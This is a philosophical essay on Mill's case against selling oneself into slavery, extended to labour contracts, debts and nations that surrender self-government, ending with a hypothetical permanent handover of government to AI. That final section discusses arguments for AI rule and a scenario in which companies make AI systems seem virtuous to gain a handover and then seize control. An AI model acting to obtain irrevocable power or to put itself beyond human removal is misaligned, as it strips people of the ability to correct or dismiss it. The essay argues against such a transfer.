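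Even if lower wages count as harm, they do not explain what is wrong with the contracts, because a free immigrant who accepts low pay competes with American workers just as a bound one does. The bound immigrant differs in being unable to leave his employer, so the objection is again about what the contract does to him. Mill suggested telling the immigrants that the contracts were not legally binding. That would have helped them directly, and it fits the liberty principle much better than his proposal to punish people for entering into the contracts.

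### When agreed service becomes involuntary

English workers who quit early or disobeyed their employers could also go to prison for up to three months. Steinfeld (2002), in *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person*, explains that many nineteenth-century lawmakers saw this as an ordinary way to enforce a free contract, since most workers were too poor to pay damages. Between 1857 and 1875, English employers and magistrates used these laws against about 10,000 workers a year. Prussia had a similar law with a maximum of fourteen days in prison, and abolished it for factory workers in 1869. Parliament repealed the English penalties in 1875, after a long campaign by the unions.

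Mill might not have objected to these laws in 1859. In *On Liberty* he says that the state cannot punish idleness "without tyranny", but he makes exceptions for people living on public support and for idleness that is a breach of contract. Read literally, the second exception would let a court punish a worker who stopped working before his term was up. That is hard to reconcile with what he told George ten years later.

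Steinfeld argues that liberals were committed to both freedom of contract and freedom of the person, and that the two conflict. Complete freedom of contract would let people bind themselves to an employer for decades, and the law can protect freedom of the person only by restricting freedom of contract. American courts disagreed about which should take priority, in cases about whether service that someone had agreed to could be "involuntary servitude".

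In 1821 Mary Clark, a Black woman in Indiana, asked the state's highest court to release her from a contract to work as a servant for twenty years. The judges accepted that she had signed it voluntarily. They said that the law would presume she was willing as long as she served without complaint, but that her application to leave proved she was no longer willing. Holding her to the contract would be involuntary servitude, so they freed her. In 1859 Mill gave much the same reason for rejecting slave contracts.

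In *Phoebe v. Jay* (1828), the Illinois Supreme Court took the other view, that service was voluntary if the servant had freely agreed to it, even if the law later forced her to continue. But it did not think that Phoebe, who had signed for forty years, had freely agreed, because if she had refused, her master could have sent her back to a place where she would be a slave.

The same question came up in 1891 in the Kingdom of Hawaii, in *Hilo Sugar Company v. Mioshi*. According to the Hawaiian Reports, Mioshi had signed a contract in Japan with an agent of Hawaii's Board of Immigration, which sent him to work for the sugar company. After about two years he told the court that he was unwilling to go on, and that he had never had the power "to alienate his liberty". The court ruled for the company. Chief Justice Judd wrote that a contract a man makes freely does not become involuntary servitude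 just because he changes his mind. He added that the kingdom's agriculture depended largely on such contracts.

Hawaiian law limited service contracts to five years, and shortened contracts made abroad to ten years if they were longer. The law thus set a maximum term, as Humboldt recommended, but it still compelled a man to work for an employer he wanted to leave.

Justice Dole dissented because Mioshi had never chosen this employer, not because Mioshi had changed his mind. He compared the arrangement to hiring out a Honolulu cab with its horse and harness. He also quoted Judd's own dissent in an earlier case, which said that a labourer "may not so barter away his freedom in advance". Dole's objection is a good one, but it would not have helped a labourer who had picked the sugar company himself and then come to hate the work.

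The United States Supreme Court agreed with the Illinois view in 1897, in a case about merchant sailors who had deserted their ship in Oregon. The majority warned that otherwise a soldier could leave on the eve of battle, or a sailor in the middle of a storm. Such dangers are a reason to make people wait until they can leave without endangering others, but not to hold them for the rest of their contracts. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that service became involuntary as soon as anyone forced a person to continue it. As Steinfeld shows, the Court adopted Harlan's position in 1905, and in 1911 it applied that position to a farm worker named Lonzo Bailey.

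### Why debts of money are different

Bailey had agreed to work for a year on an Alabama farm for $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, to be repaid by deducting $1.25 a month from his wages. He left in early February 1908 without repaying the advance. Under Alabama law, this was enough for a jury to find that he had meant to defraud the company, and the state's courts did not let him testify about his intent. The judge fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

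The Supreme Court struck down the law. Justice Hughes wrote for the majority that breaking such a contract makes a debtor liable for the loss he causes, "but not to enforced labor", so Bailey might owe the company money but could not be made to work out the rest of the year.

Mill's exemption for money makes the same distinction, though he never explains why. Humboldt's separation of contracts that concern the person from other contracts suggests a reason. A borrower can raise the money in any lawful way, and the lender has no say in where he lives or whom he works for. Repayment is also closer to doing "some one thing" than to continuing a way of life, so the doubts Mill raises in the *Principles* hardly apply to it. Since a borrower has usually received the money already, a right to withdraw would let him keep it without repaying.

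Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented in Bailey's case, pointing out that damages push people to keep their promises, just as a fine does. If a contract ought not to be made, he said, the state should prohibit it, and if it is fair, the state may as well enforce it effectively. Steinfeld thinks Holmes was right about the logic. Prison and damages both make a worker choose between staying and something unpleasant, so calling one choice coerced and the other voluntary is a political and moral decision.

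In *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom*, the legal scholar Noah Zatz considers a possible answer, that a sheriff may sell a debtor's couch but may not lay hands on his body. Zatz does not think this makes the debtor free, because someone without property must work or go hungry, and the law will stop him from taking other people's food or sleeping on their land.

Holmes and Steinfeld are right that the pressure is a matter of degree, but the degree affects what we can infer from a person's staying. Staying on the farm to avoid a debt of $15 would have shown that leaving was not worth $15 to Bailey. Staying to avoid 136 days of hard labour would have shown only that he preferred the farm to hard labour. Damages also leave a worker free to go to another employer, while prison does not. Zatz's point about poverty still matters, because a man who cannot earn his living elsewhere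 may stay in a very bad job. But that is a reason to give him better alternatives, and it does not justify imprisoning him for leaving.

This also answers Holmes's claim that a fair contract deserves effective enforcement. A year's work for fair wages can be good to agree to, but it can still be wrong to use prison to make someone finish the year.

The exemption for money needs limits, however, because a debt too large to repay can return a person to servitude. This would happen to the benevolent seller if a court made him work until he had repaid the sale price. Bankruptcy law prevents this by cancelling debts that people cannot pay, so a legal system that voids self-sales has good reason to allow bankruptcy too.

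### How long a term can be

Mill does not set a maximum term for contracts, and his argument does not imply a single limit for all of them. How long a court may force someone to keep working is a separate question from how long he may owe compensation if he leaves.

On the fifth step, forced work should end when the worker objects, or as soon afterwards as he can leave without endangering anyone, which for a sailor may mean waiting for the next port. A five-year limit like Hawaii's is much better than none, but a labourer who changes his mind in the first month still faces almost five years of compelled service.

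A duty to pay compensation can last longer, because here the expectations that Mill raised against Humboldt matter. Suppose an employer pays $3,000 to bring a worker from abroad and recovers $100 of it each month she works. If she leaves after 12 months, he has lost $1,800, and it seems fair that she should owe him up to that amount. After 30 months he has recovered everything, and she should owe him nothing if she gives reasonable notice. The length of the term then depends on how much the other party has put at risk, and the worker owes less the longer she serves.

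Some employers will refuse to pay the $3,000 if they can only sue a worker who has no money. Holmes warned that workers would get worse terms if employers had no remedy against them. This hurts people who cannot pay for their own passage. But the same reasoning would support enforcing a self-sale, since a buyer will also pay more for a slave who cannot leave, and Mill accepted that loss to the seller when he approved of voiding the sale.

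How long a contract may bind a worker should also depend on how much power it gives the employer. In 1856 the highest court of Massachusetts held that a contract came close to slavery if the worker could not leave before it expired and the employer alone decided what she would do and where. An engineer who agrees to finish one bridge knows roughly what her employer can ask of her, while a servant who must do anything, anywhere, can hardly predict what a year of service will be like. The servant's term should therefore be shorter, even if her employer has spent as much on her.

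Marriage does not fit this scheme well. A woman who gave up her career for her husband does not recover the loss month by month while he stays, and if he leaves after twenty years she may have lost more than if he had left after two. A court can divide their property and order him to support her and the children, perhaps for many years, without requiring him to live with her.

The servant who was bound for life under Blackstone's law and came to hate the work after five years is an easier case. By then his master has probably recovered the cost of hiring him. On this account, the servant should be free to give notice and leave without needing a judge to agree that his reasons were good.

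## A people that gives up governing itself

A nation that makes one man its permanent ruler decides for everyone who lives there and everyone born there later, whereas a servant's decision to give notice mainly concerns himself and his master. In the slavery passage, Mill does not say whether his argument extends to such a nation. He wrote a good deal elsewhere about peoples who stop governing themselves, but his main objection to their doing so differs from his objection to selling oneself into slavery.

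### Whom the agreement binds

Mill begins the slavery paragraph in *On Liberty* by saying that a group of people may settle their joint affairs by agreement, provided those affairs "regard no persons but themselves". In the opening chapter, he also requires that the members be of full age and that nobody has forced or deceived them into combining.

A nation hardly ever meets these conditions. Suppose 60 of a community's 100 adults vote to make one man ruler for life, with no way of removing him, and 40 vote against. The 60 have given up their own share in the government, and also the shares of the other 40 and of all the children.

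Something like this happened in France in December 1851, when Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the elected president, seized full power in a coup and then asked the country's men to approve it in a vote. More than seven million voted yes and about 640,000 voted no. Louis-Napoleon had arrested his leading opponents and put much of the country under martial law, so many of the yes votes are poor evidence of free consent.

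A majority that surrenders everyone's self-government is acting on other people, which the liberty principle does not cover. Soon after the slavery passage, Mill says that a man should be free to do as he likes in his own concerns but not "in acting for another", on the pretext that the other person's affairs are his own. He complains that people treat a man's children almost as parts of himself, and voters who give away their grandchildren's right to vote make the same mistake.

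A constitution that stops a majority from abolishing elections keeps it from giving away what belongs partly to others. Mill can therefore accept such a constitution without the special exception he needs to forbid selling oneself into slavery, which is a self-regarding act.

A people's decision to give up governing itself binds dissenters and children, but that alone does not condemn it. Every law, even one to build a road, binds people who voted against it and children who could not vote, and Mill accepts that society may make a person bear his fair share of the common defence against his will. The surrender can therefore be judged by its effects on everyone it binds, but it might still be justified.

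An irrevocable surrender of self-government would need a much better justification than an ordinary law does, because people who dislike a road tax can campaign to repeal it, and children can repeal it when they grow up. The surrender takes that remedy away from the 40 who opposed it, from the children, and from any of the 60 who come to regret their vote.

A unanimous settlement would be closer to self-sale. If 200 childless adults bought an island and agreed to obey one member of the group in everything until they died, nobody else would have a stake in the agreement, and Mill's six steps would apply to each settler much as they apply to someone who sells himself into slavery. If a settler wanted to leave after four years, a court on the mainland would have no more reason to send him back than to return a runaway slave. But the resemblance weakens when the first child is born on the island,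 because the agreement then governs someone who never made it.

### Government of each by all the rest

A nation that gives up elections loses something different from what a man loses when he sells himself. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes how people who had long tried to limit their rulers' power began to demand rulers they could appoint and dismiss. Some of them concluded that a people governing itself needed no protection from its own power. Mill thinks the experience of democratic republics refuted them. He argues that this self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest", and that the will of the people means in practice the will of the majority, or of those who get themselves accepted as the majority.

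A voter in a country of ten million voters has a very small share in governing everybody, which is different from choosing his own trade or religion. If he loses that share, he may still have his trade, his religion and his friends. Mill says that no society without such personal liberties is free, "whatever may be its form of government", so a democracy can fail his test, and an autocrat who left private life alone might meet much of it. A subject of that autocrat has not given up all future use of his liberty, as the third step says a slave does, so political surrender differs from slavery in more than scale.

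Mill nevertheless compares the two in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he imagines an absolute monarch who allows a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and consults elected councils. His subjects would know that he could at any moment withdraw whatever liberty they had, and that they were "legally slaves, though of a prudent or indulgent master". Lovett makes the same complaint about the kindly slave owner.

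A majority can also take away private liberties, and Mill feared that it would. But he thought it makes a great difference to people's character whether they have a share in making the rules and can openly try to change them, while the subjects of an absolute monarch can only hope that the rules will change.

Giving up self-government resembles selling oneself into slavery most closely when the ruler gets wide power and nobody can take it back. If the ruler may regulate marriage, work and worship as he pleases, his subjects' position is close to a slave's. A people that handed over only taxation and foreign policy, and left courts to protect private life, would lose much less. But a ruler whom nobody can remove may eventually overrule the courts.

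### Liberties at a great man's feet

In the first chapter of *Considerations*, Mill argues that people can choose their form of government only if they are willing to accept it, do what is necessary to keep it standing, and do what it requires of them. He rejects both the view that a constitution is like a machine that any nation can install and the view that constitutions simply grow.

Mill argues that a people may want free government and still fail to keep it. They may be too lazy or timid to defend it, or someone may trick them out of it. Or "momentary discouragement, or temporary panic, or a fit of enthusiasm for an individual" may lead them to surrender their liberties to a great man, or to trust him with powers that let him overturn their institutions. In all these cases, Mill calls them "more or less unfit for liberty".

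Mill thinks people with these weaknesses are unlikely to stay free for long, though even a short period of freedom may have done them good. He does not call the surrender void or contradictory here, and his judgement about their character and prospects does not entitle anyone else to rule them.

The passage does give some support to a soft-paternalist objection. Feinberg would doubt that a choice made in panic or sudden enthusiasm was voluntary enough, especially if it was hard to reverse. A constitution can apply a similar test by requiring two votes, several years apart, before any change to the electoral system. This would keep a people from giving up self-government in a panic, but it would not stop a people who were calm and still wanted to do so years later.

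Mill returns to the subject in the fourth chapter with France in mind. Some nations, he says, care more about the chance of governing others than about being left alone. Each citizen is like a private soldier who gives up his freedom of action to his general and is content so long as the army wins. Mill says this picture would exaggerate the character of the French, but he thinks they are enough like it that their experiment with votes for all men ended by giving one man the power to send "any number of the rest", without trial, to imprisonment at Lambessa in Algeria or Cayenne in French Guiana.

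The one man is plainly Louis-Napoleon, though Mill does not name him or discuss the votes by which he had the nation approve his rule. Mill complains that those who accepted this ruler had given him power over everyone else, not that Frenchmen had wronged themselves. This fits the principle of *On Liberty* very well, since a man whom the government transports to Cayenne without trial has been harmed by other people, even if most of his neighbours voted for the ruler who sent him.

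### The good despot

In the third chapter of *Considerations*, Mill argues that despotism would not be the best form of government even if a good despot could be guaranteed. People in his day often said that it would be, which he calls "a radical and most pernicious misconception".

Mill first points out that the saying assumes a despot with accurate information about every branch of the administration in every district, and enough time to attend to all of it. Otherwise the despot would have to choose many honest and able subordinates, including a few he could trust to supervise the others. Mill doubts that anyone capable of this would agree to do it, except to rescue a country from something intolerable. Mill then grants the assumption and imagines a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who makes good laws, taxes fairly and appoints the best people.

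Mill objects to how such rule affects everyone else. Because the ruler manages their common affairs and does their thinking about them, people have little reason to inform themselves or to care about the country, and the abilities they do not use decline. Mill describes their minds as consenting to "this abdication of their own energies". He had used similar language about the person who sells himself into slavery, who "abdicates his liberty". He does not think that consent makes the result acceptable in either case.

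The argument resembles the version of the self-defeat reading that treats choosing as part of a good life. But it applies to less of a person's life, because the despot's subjects still make decisions about their families and work. Mill admits that these decisions will preserve some practical intelligence within narrow limits.

Mill does not treat his case against the good despot as an argument from the liberty principle. At the end of *On Liberty* he discusses why people should run juries, local councils and charities for themselves even where officials would do it better. He says the practice educates them, but he calls these matters "questions of development", not "questions of liberty", and says they are connected with liberty only indirectly. His case against the good despot is mostly of this kind. It gives a people an excellent reason not to choose a despot, but it does not show that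 the liberty principle forbids the choice.

Mill also has an argument about security, which is closer to the second step of the slavery passage. In *Considerations* he says that people's interests are safe only if they can stand up for them. His example is the British Parliament, where working men had no representatives. He believed that most members sincerely wanted to help the poor, and that they even erred by being too generous. Yet when workers went on strike, hardly a leading member doubted that the employers were entirely right, because no member saw the matter as a worker did.

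He concludes that no intention of protecting other people, however sincere, can "make it safe or salutary to tie up their own hands". This is the book's best sentence for extending the slavery argument to nations. Even a ruler who never turns cruel may fail to notice something that matters to the people he governs, and they can correct the mistake if they can dismiss him.

Mill argues that if a wise despot let people speak freely so that he could learn from them, as a defender of despotism might propose, public opinion would sooner or later turn against him on some question. He would then have to give way and become a constitutional king, silence his critics, or face a conflict with the nation that he would eventually lose. Similarly, Mill argues that a despot could justify his power by educating his people, but that any education that does not turn them into machines will make them want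 to control their own affairs.

If Mill is right, a despotism cannot be both good and permanent, because the ruler has to choose between keeping his subjects passive and losing his power. But his evidence is thin. He supports his claim that education makes people want freedom with one example, the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who came to want it even though Jesuits had taught them. An educated people might read newspapers, argue about policy and still prefer to leave the decisions to someone better at making them. Mill would have to say that most of them would stop bothering to argue. That psychological claim is plausible, but he does not prove it.

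Mill concludes that in a civilised country a good despot does more damage than a bad one. Under a good despot, a people may lose the ability to take its power back before it has reason to. Mill says the Romans put up with the brutal emperor Tiberius because nearly two generations of "mild slavery" under Augustus had left them without the spirit to rebel.

### Dictators for a limited time

Mill accepts absolute power in the form of a temporary dictatorship "in cases of extreme exigency", and notes that free nations of the ancient world sometimes chose one to cure a political disease that milder remedies could not. But he thinks a people can be excused for accepting a dictator, even for a strictly limited term, only if the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever prevents the nation from being free.

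His examples are Solon and Pittacus, Greek statesmen of the early sixth century BC. The Athenians gave Solon authority to rewrite their laws when many poor citizens had lost their land or freedom to creditors. He cancelled debts, banned loans in which borrowers pledged their own bodies, and then left the city for ten years. Pittacus ruled Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, for about ten years and then resigned. Solon is an especially apt example for Mill because he used extraordinary power to stop Athenians from falling into slavery through their own contracts.

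A dictatorship of this kind is total or nearly total, but temporary, like the year of slavery that most people would want the law to void. Mill allows the dictatorship because the dictator's task is to restore the people's ability to govern themselves. The emergency also matters, because a nation at risk of civil war may have no other way of staying free, whereas a man who sells himself for a year is seldom protecting his freedom.

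The exception is narrow, and it depends on the dictator giving up power. Louis-Napoleon's power was also temporary at first. The French constitution of 1848 gave him a four-year term and barred him from standing again immediately, and he carried out his coup after the assembly failed to change the rule. A time limit protects a people only if someone other than the ruler can enforce it, so a nation that gives a dictator command of the army, the courts and the police has to rely mainly on his character.

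Mill excuses temporary power because it restores freedom, and that reason cannot justify permanent power. This is his clearest statement about whether a people may give up governing itself. It may do so temporarily, in an emergency, in order to govern itself again.

### How long a nation may bind itself

Mill wrote most directly about permanent commitments by nations in "Treaty Obligations" (1870), reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. Russia had just repudiated the part of the 1856 treaty ending the Crimean War that barred it from keeping a fleet on the Black Sea. Many people in Britain wanted to make Russia comply, by force if necessary. Mill thought that broken treaties were a great evil, but that nations had caused this evil by making promises they could not expect anyone to keep.

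Mill proposed that nations should make treaties only for a term of years, as they already did with commercial treaties. He argued that they "cannot rightfully bind themselves or others" for longer than human beings can foresee, because circumstances may change so that keeping the promise becomes unwise or even wrong. He saw no good reason why agreements for mutual advantage should not come up for regular renewal. He thought the treaty of 1856, which was written as perpetual but lasted fourteen years, would probably have lasted its full term if that term had been twenty or twenty-five years.

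This is the argument about irrevocable decisions in the *Principles*, applied to countries. Mill makes the same exception for completed acts. When a treaty expires, its continuing restrictions lapse, but the losing side does not get back the money it paid or the territory it gave up, because that transfer is over and undoing it would amount to a new attack.

Mill thought that restrictions victors impose on a nation as punishment should last no more than about a generation. They should end once most of the adult population has grown up since the offence, because the people bearing the penalty are then no longer, as a body, the people who did wrong. If people come of age at 21 and half of all adults are under 41, this takes 20 years. Mill was writing about penalties, but his reason applies at least as strongly when a people votes to surrender its own government. Twenty years after the vote,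 most of the adults living under the ruler would have been too young to take part in it, and holding them to their parents' decision is hardly fairer than punishing them for their parents' offence.

The essay also helps with the question of who can refuse to enforce such a surrender. A court can refuse to enforce a self-sale, but no court stands above a nation, and a ruler who takes over the government takes over its judges as well. The surrender therefore counts as void only if other people treat it that way. Later citizens may organise to replace the ruler without thinking that they are breaking a promise. Soldiers and officials may refuse to obey him if the old vote is his only claim to authority. Foreign governments should not help him keep power on the ground that his people once agreed to it.

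Mill supports the rule for foreign governments. He says that a treaty requiring a country to "maintain one form of government, or abjure another" violates the equality of nations. Outsiders therefore may not hold a people to its autocrat or bind it by treaty never to have one. As with the Mormons, he would let people live under an arrangement he detested but deny that arrangement the help of other countries.

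### Peoples Mill thought unready for liberty

Mill's acceptance of despotism over "barbarians" is an obvious objection to finding in him any principle against giving up self-government. In *On Liberty* he allows such despotism if it improves them, and says that until a people can learn from free and equal discussion, the best it can hope for is to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if it is lucky enough to find one. The remark also applied to his own time, since he had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

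In *Considerations*, Mill says that some peoples have not yet learned to obey any law and would elect an assembly as unruly as themselves. He thinks others are so used to submission that they would choose their tyrants as representatives. He credits the medieval French kings with protecting serfs and towns from local lords, and says that only despotic rule or a general massacre could free the serfs of Russia. Tsar Alexander II freed them by decree in the year the book appeared. Mill also says that conquest by a more advanced nation is often of the greatest advantage to the conquered.

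The objection is correct but incomplete. Mill thinks a foreign company may legitimately govern millions of people without their consent, so he does not believe that every people has an inalienable right to self-government. He judges self-government by its results and considers it the best arrangement for those who can use it.

Mill's defence of despotism does not show that a people able to govern itself may give that up. Like his defence of temporary dictatorship, it requires the ruler to be making his subjects fit for freedom. By that standard, a despot who meant to rule for ever and kept his subjects passive would have no justification, even over a people Mill called barbarous. Mill also believed that every nation he was concerned with in *On Liberty* had long since passed the stage at which compulsion for its own good was acceptable.

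More seriously, Mill did not apply his argument about security to the people he excluded from self-government. If well-meaning members of Parliament could not see a strike as an English worker saw it, an official in London was even less likely to see a land tax as an Indian farmer saw it. A ruler who decides when his subjects are ready for liberty also has a strong reason to keep finding that they are not. Mill himself says that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine do nothing but create them.

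Mill's exclusion of peoples he considers unfit for liberty could also undo his case against surrender. He says that a nation that lays its liberties at a great man's feet has shown itself more or less unfit for liberty, and he thinks despotism can be right for unfit peoples. A new ruler could therefore cite the surrender as proof that he ought to stay. Mill can answer that the ruler must still show he is preparing the people to govern themselves, which a man who has accepted power for life is unlikely to be doing. But the argument is safer without the exclusion, because Mill's reasons for distrusting unaccountable rulers, including sincere ones, do not depend on how civilised their subjects are.

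### Ellerman on consent to slavery and consent to autocracy

In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, David Ellerman reaches a similar conclusion about surrender with an argument that avoids this difficulty. He shows that writers who accepted voluntary slavery often accepted voluntary autocracy for the same reason. In 1625 Grotius asked why, if any man may make himself a slave, a whole people may not transfer its right to govern itself to one or more persons and keep no share of it. Thomas Hobbes imagined everyone agreeing with everyone else to give up that right to a sovereign. In the twentieth century Nozick, who would allow voluntary slavery, thought that someone who moved to a privately owned town would have no right to a say in running it unless the owner had granted one.

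Both slavery and autocracy can therefore rest on consent in theory, so defining democracy as government by consent does not distinguish it from autocracy. In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman finds the more important distinction in a medieval dispute about Rome. Roman lawyers had held that the people gave all their power to the emperor. Some medieval writers thought this transfer was permanent, while others thought the people had only granted the emperor the use of their power and could take it back. Ellerman calls the first alienation and the second delegation, and thinks democratic theory began with the claim that a people can only delegate its power.

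Ellerman argues that a person cannot hand himself over to someone else as he could a shovel. Whoever receives the shovel decides how to use it and is responsible for the results. A person who has signed himself over still has to decide to obey, and he remains partly responsible for what he does. Ellerman points out that the law already treats people this way when a crime occurs. A hired criminal is guilty along with his employer, and a court in Alabama before the Civil War said that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things in civil matters. Ellerman concludes that a contract giving a person the legal position of a thing rests on a fiction and is invalid, however sincerely the person agreed to it. He regards a people's agreement to become subjects as a collective version of the same contract.

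Mill asks what purpose liberty serves and whether the seller can later withdraw, while Ellerman asks whether anyone can transfer what the contract is supposed to transfer. Ellerman does not need to show that the seller will regret the sale or decline in ability. His argument covers the 200 settlers on their island even if they stay content until they die, and it makes no exception for peoples whom someone else considers backward.

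This argument also condemns far more than Mill's does. Ellerman (2015) accepts in *Does classical liberalism imply democracy?* that it rules out ordinary employment as well as slavery, because a person can no more transfer his will for a day than for a lifetime. He thinks people should be members of the firms they work in. He quotes the economist James Mill, John Stuart's father, who wrote that an employer and a slave owner differ only in how they buy labour, one by the day or year and the other all at once. That difference is crucial for the younger Mill, because a labourer hired by the week can choose again when the week ends.

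Ellerman's argument is also less convincing for a people than for a slave. The subject of an autocrat may own a house, sue his neighbour and leave property to his children, so the law does not treat him as a thing. He has lost his share in public decisions, but a citizen who is always in the minority does not get his way in them either, and nobody says that the law treats that citizen as a thing. Ellerman can reply that the citizen remains one of the people for whom the government acts. That is a good reason to prefer democracy, but it concerns whom a government should answer to, and it does not follow from the fact that nobody can hand over his will.

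The two views lead to different conclusions about charter cities, which Ellerman discusses as a current proposal. A company or a foreign agency would govern a new city under laws that the residents could not change, and people would show their consent by moving there. Ellerman rejects this because the residents would be transferring their right to govern themselves. Mill would probably dislike it too, since it would weaken their public spirit. But the fifth step of his slavery argument gives no reason to void the arrangement for an adult who chose to come and can easily leave, because staying is some evidence that the city suits that person.

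A nation is harder to leave than a charter city, because an emigrant needs another country to let him in and may have to give up his language, his profession and most of the people he knows. A few thousand dissatisfied residents could move out of a charter city within a year, but fifty million people cannot move out of France. If they have also lost the power to change their government, their staying is almost no evidence that they accept it.

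## A deliberate and permanent transfer of government to AI

Suppose a country debates for ten years whether AI systems would govern it better than politicians do, and then votes to give them permanent authority to make or repeal any law. No election, court or official can overrule them or take that authority back. People keep their homes, jobs and religions unless the systems change the laws that protect them.

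This handover is permanent, and it could also be total, because whoever has final authority over the laws can regulate any part of life. In these respects it resembles the absolute monarchy that Mill described in *Considerations*, but it would be harder to reverse. AI systems might govern indefinitely, whereas a human ruler's death gives his subjects a chance to change the government. AI systems might also do most of the work for which a human ruler depends on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse to obey him.

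Mill doubted that a despot could keep track of a whole country's administration. That objection is much weaker against AI systems that can read every report and answer every petition, so the case against AI rule has to rest on something other than incompetence.

### Albania's AI minister

A government can give AI a public role without making it permanent. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as a cabinet minister. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that he put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The German broadcaster DW reported that Rama is directly responsible for Diella. He can therefore presumably end its role, and voters can remove him.

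More than a year later, Diella does not decide who wins contracts. Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026, and Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* announced in its headline that everything would go through Diella. But according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, people would still make the decisions. Diella would collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. Work on the new electronic system was about to start.

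Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. Still, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony that a minister created to fight corruption had spent its first year alongside officials accused of it.

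An AI system that nobody can bribe still depends on the people who build and run it, and they may be corrupt. In Albania, prosecutors can charge them, and the prime minister can take Diella's duties away. After a permanent transfer, a country would have neither remedy unless the AI systems allowed it.

### Why a society might hand over power

The most obvious reason for a transfer is that AI systems might govern better. An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, supports handing power to systems that are good at moral reflection. People have often been badly wrong about morality, as the history of slavery shows, and a better reasoner might notice mistakes they are making now. The essay's readers understand the proposal to mean that the systems would discover moral truths or, if there are none, work out a compromise between people's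 values.

In replies to readers, the essay's author supports handing government to AI only if people first make "smart, reflective, virtuous AIs" and have guarantees that they have succeeded. The author also expects nearly all minds to be digital eventually, in which case a government accountable only to humans would ignore most of the minds it affected. One critic replies that people might build a few very large minds instead of many small ones.

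Another argument is that people may owe AI systems legal freedoms. Children can grow up, gain the legal freedoms of adults and become powerful, and hardly anyone thinks the older generation should prevent this. If an AI system had the abilities and preferences that entitle an adult to those freedoms, it would seem unfair to refuse them only because the system is not biological. Supporters distinguish a violent loss of human control from a peaceful one, which they compare to the decline of the landowning aristocracy during the industrial revolution, when aristocrats lost much of their influence but many prospered. They add that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to turn against humans.

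Even if this is right, it justifies much less than the transfer. An adult's freedoms include owning property, making contracts and voting, but no adult has a right to make laws that nobody else can repeal. Mill's limit on what a man may do in other people's affairs would also apply to an AI citizen. The aristocrats also kept some say in the laws they lived under, so their example fits a society that humans and AI systems govern together better than one in which humans have no say.

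The argument from better government is also incomplete, because it supports AI rule without showing why people should be unable to end it. A supporter might say that voters would dismiss a good government by mistake, or that two hostile communities might each accept an AI government only if the other could never remove it. The second reason is serious, but a rule that allowed removal only when both communities voted for it would reassure them equally well and keep removal possible.

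### Power that nobody can dismiss

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that good results might not be enough to justify power over other people. He says such power always faces presumptive objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when it serves noble ends. Great benefits might outweigh these objections, but fully answering them requires that the right people use the power in the right way and for the right purposes.

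Lazar writes mostly about people who rule through AI, such as executives whose algorithms decide what billions of users see. But he thinks a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. Permanently transferring government to AI would deliberately put it in this position.

A supporter of the transfer could say that the vote meets Lazar's requirement about who holds power, because he thinks authority over an important institution should come from the people it serves. That is a reasonable reply for the people who voted, but not for their grandchildren. Lazar's requirement about how rulers use power is that people must be able to contest decisions, and that those who govern must face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. A transfer that rules out dismissal does not meet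 this requirement, even if the vote was fair.

His objection about equality is weaker here because it concerns people who stand above their fellow citizens, and under AI rule no human would need to. Citizens might even treat one another as equals more easily than they do under politicians, although they would be equal partly because none of them could change the laws.

Green's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* directly compares dependence on AI with selling oneself into slavery. Green worries about people who delegate so many everyday tasks that they can do nothing without AI. They would still choose their goals but would need machines to achieve them, which would make them "enslaved masters". Green says that if we see people trying to sell themselves into slavery, perhaps without realising it, we owe it to them and to ourselves to stop them.

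A vote to hand over government would go further than the dependence Green describes, because AI systems would choose a society's goals as well as the means. But his comparison relies on the claim that people do not understand what they are giving up, so their choice is not voluntary in the sense of informed consent. That is plausible for someone who gradually stops doing things for himself, but voters who have argued about a transfer for ten years presumably know that they are making one.

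### What voters can know beforehand

On the soft-paternalist reading, the transfer is objectionable if the voters' consent is not informed or free enough. Feinberg would set a very high standard for that consent, since the stakes are enormous and nobody could correct a mistake.

Feinberg's would-be slave could serve a trial year, and a country could try AI government for ten years. But people could still dismiss the government during the trial, and the permanent transfer they would be voting on would take that power away. A slave's buyer has a reason to be kind until the deed is signed, and the people who control an AI system have a similar reason to make it govern well during the trial.

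One of Forethought's readers argues that companies or states could make their systems virtuous to encourage a handover and then use their access to seize control. He doubts that a parliament of several AI models would prevent this, because conspirators could manipulate all of them. The essay's author replies that systems controlled by a corporation or a state presumably would not be virtuous. That may be so, but voters would still need a way to recognise such systems and to stop anyone from changing good ones later.

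The same reader expects the chance of such a takeover to approach certainty over time. If the risk is 1 percent in each decade, the chance of at least one takeover is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The total might stay low if the risk fell quickly enough, but voters would also have to predict that decline.

It is also hard to test whether a system's moral judgement is good. Engineers can check a bridge design against known facts about steel, but philosophers disagree about many moral questions, so voters have no agreed answers to compare with the system's. They could confirm that it reasons carefully and keeps its promises, but not that it is right on questions people have always got wrong, which is where a better moral reasoner would help most.

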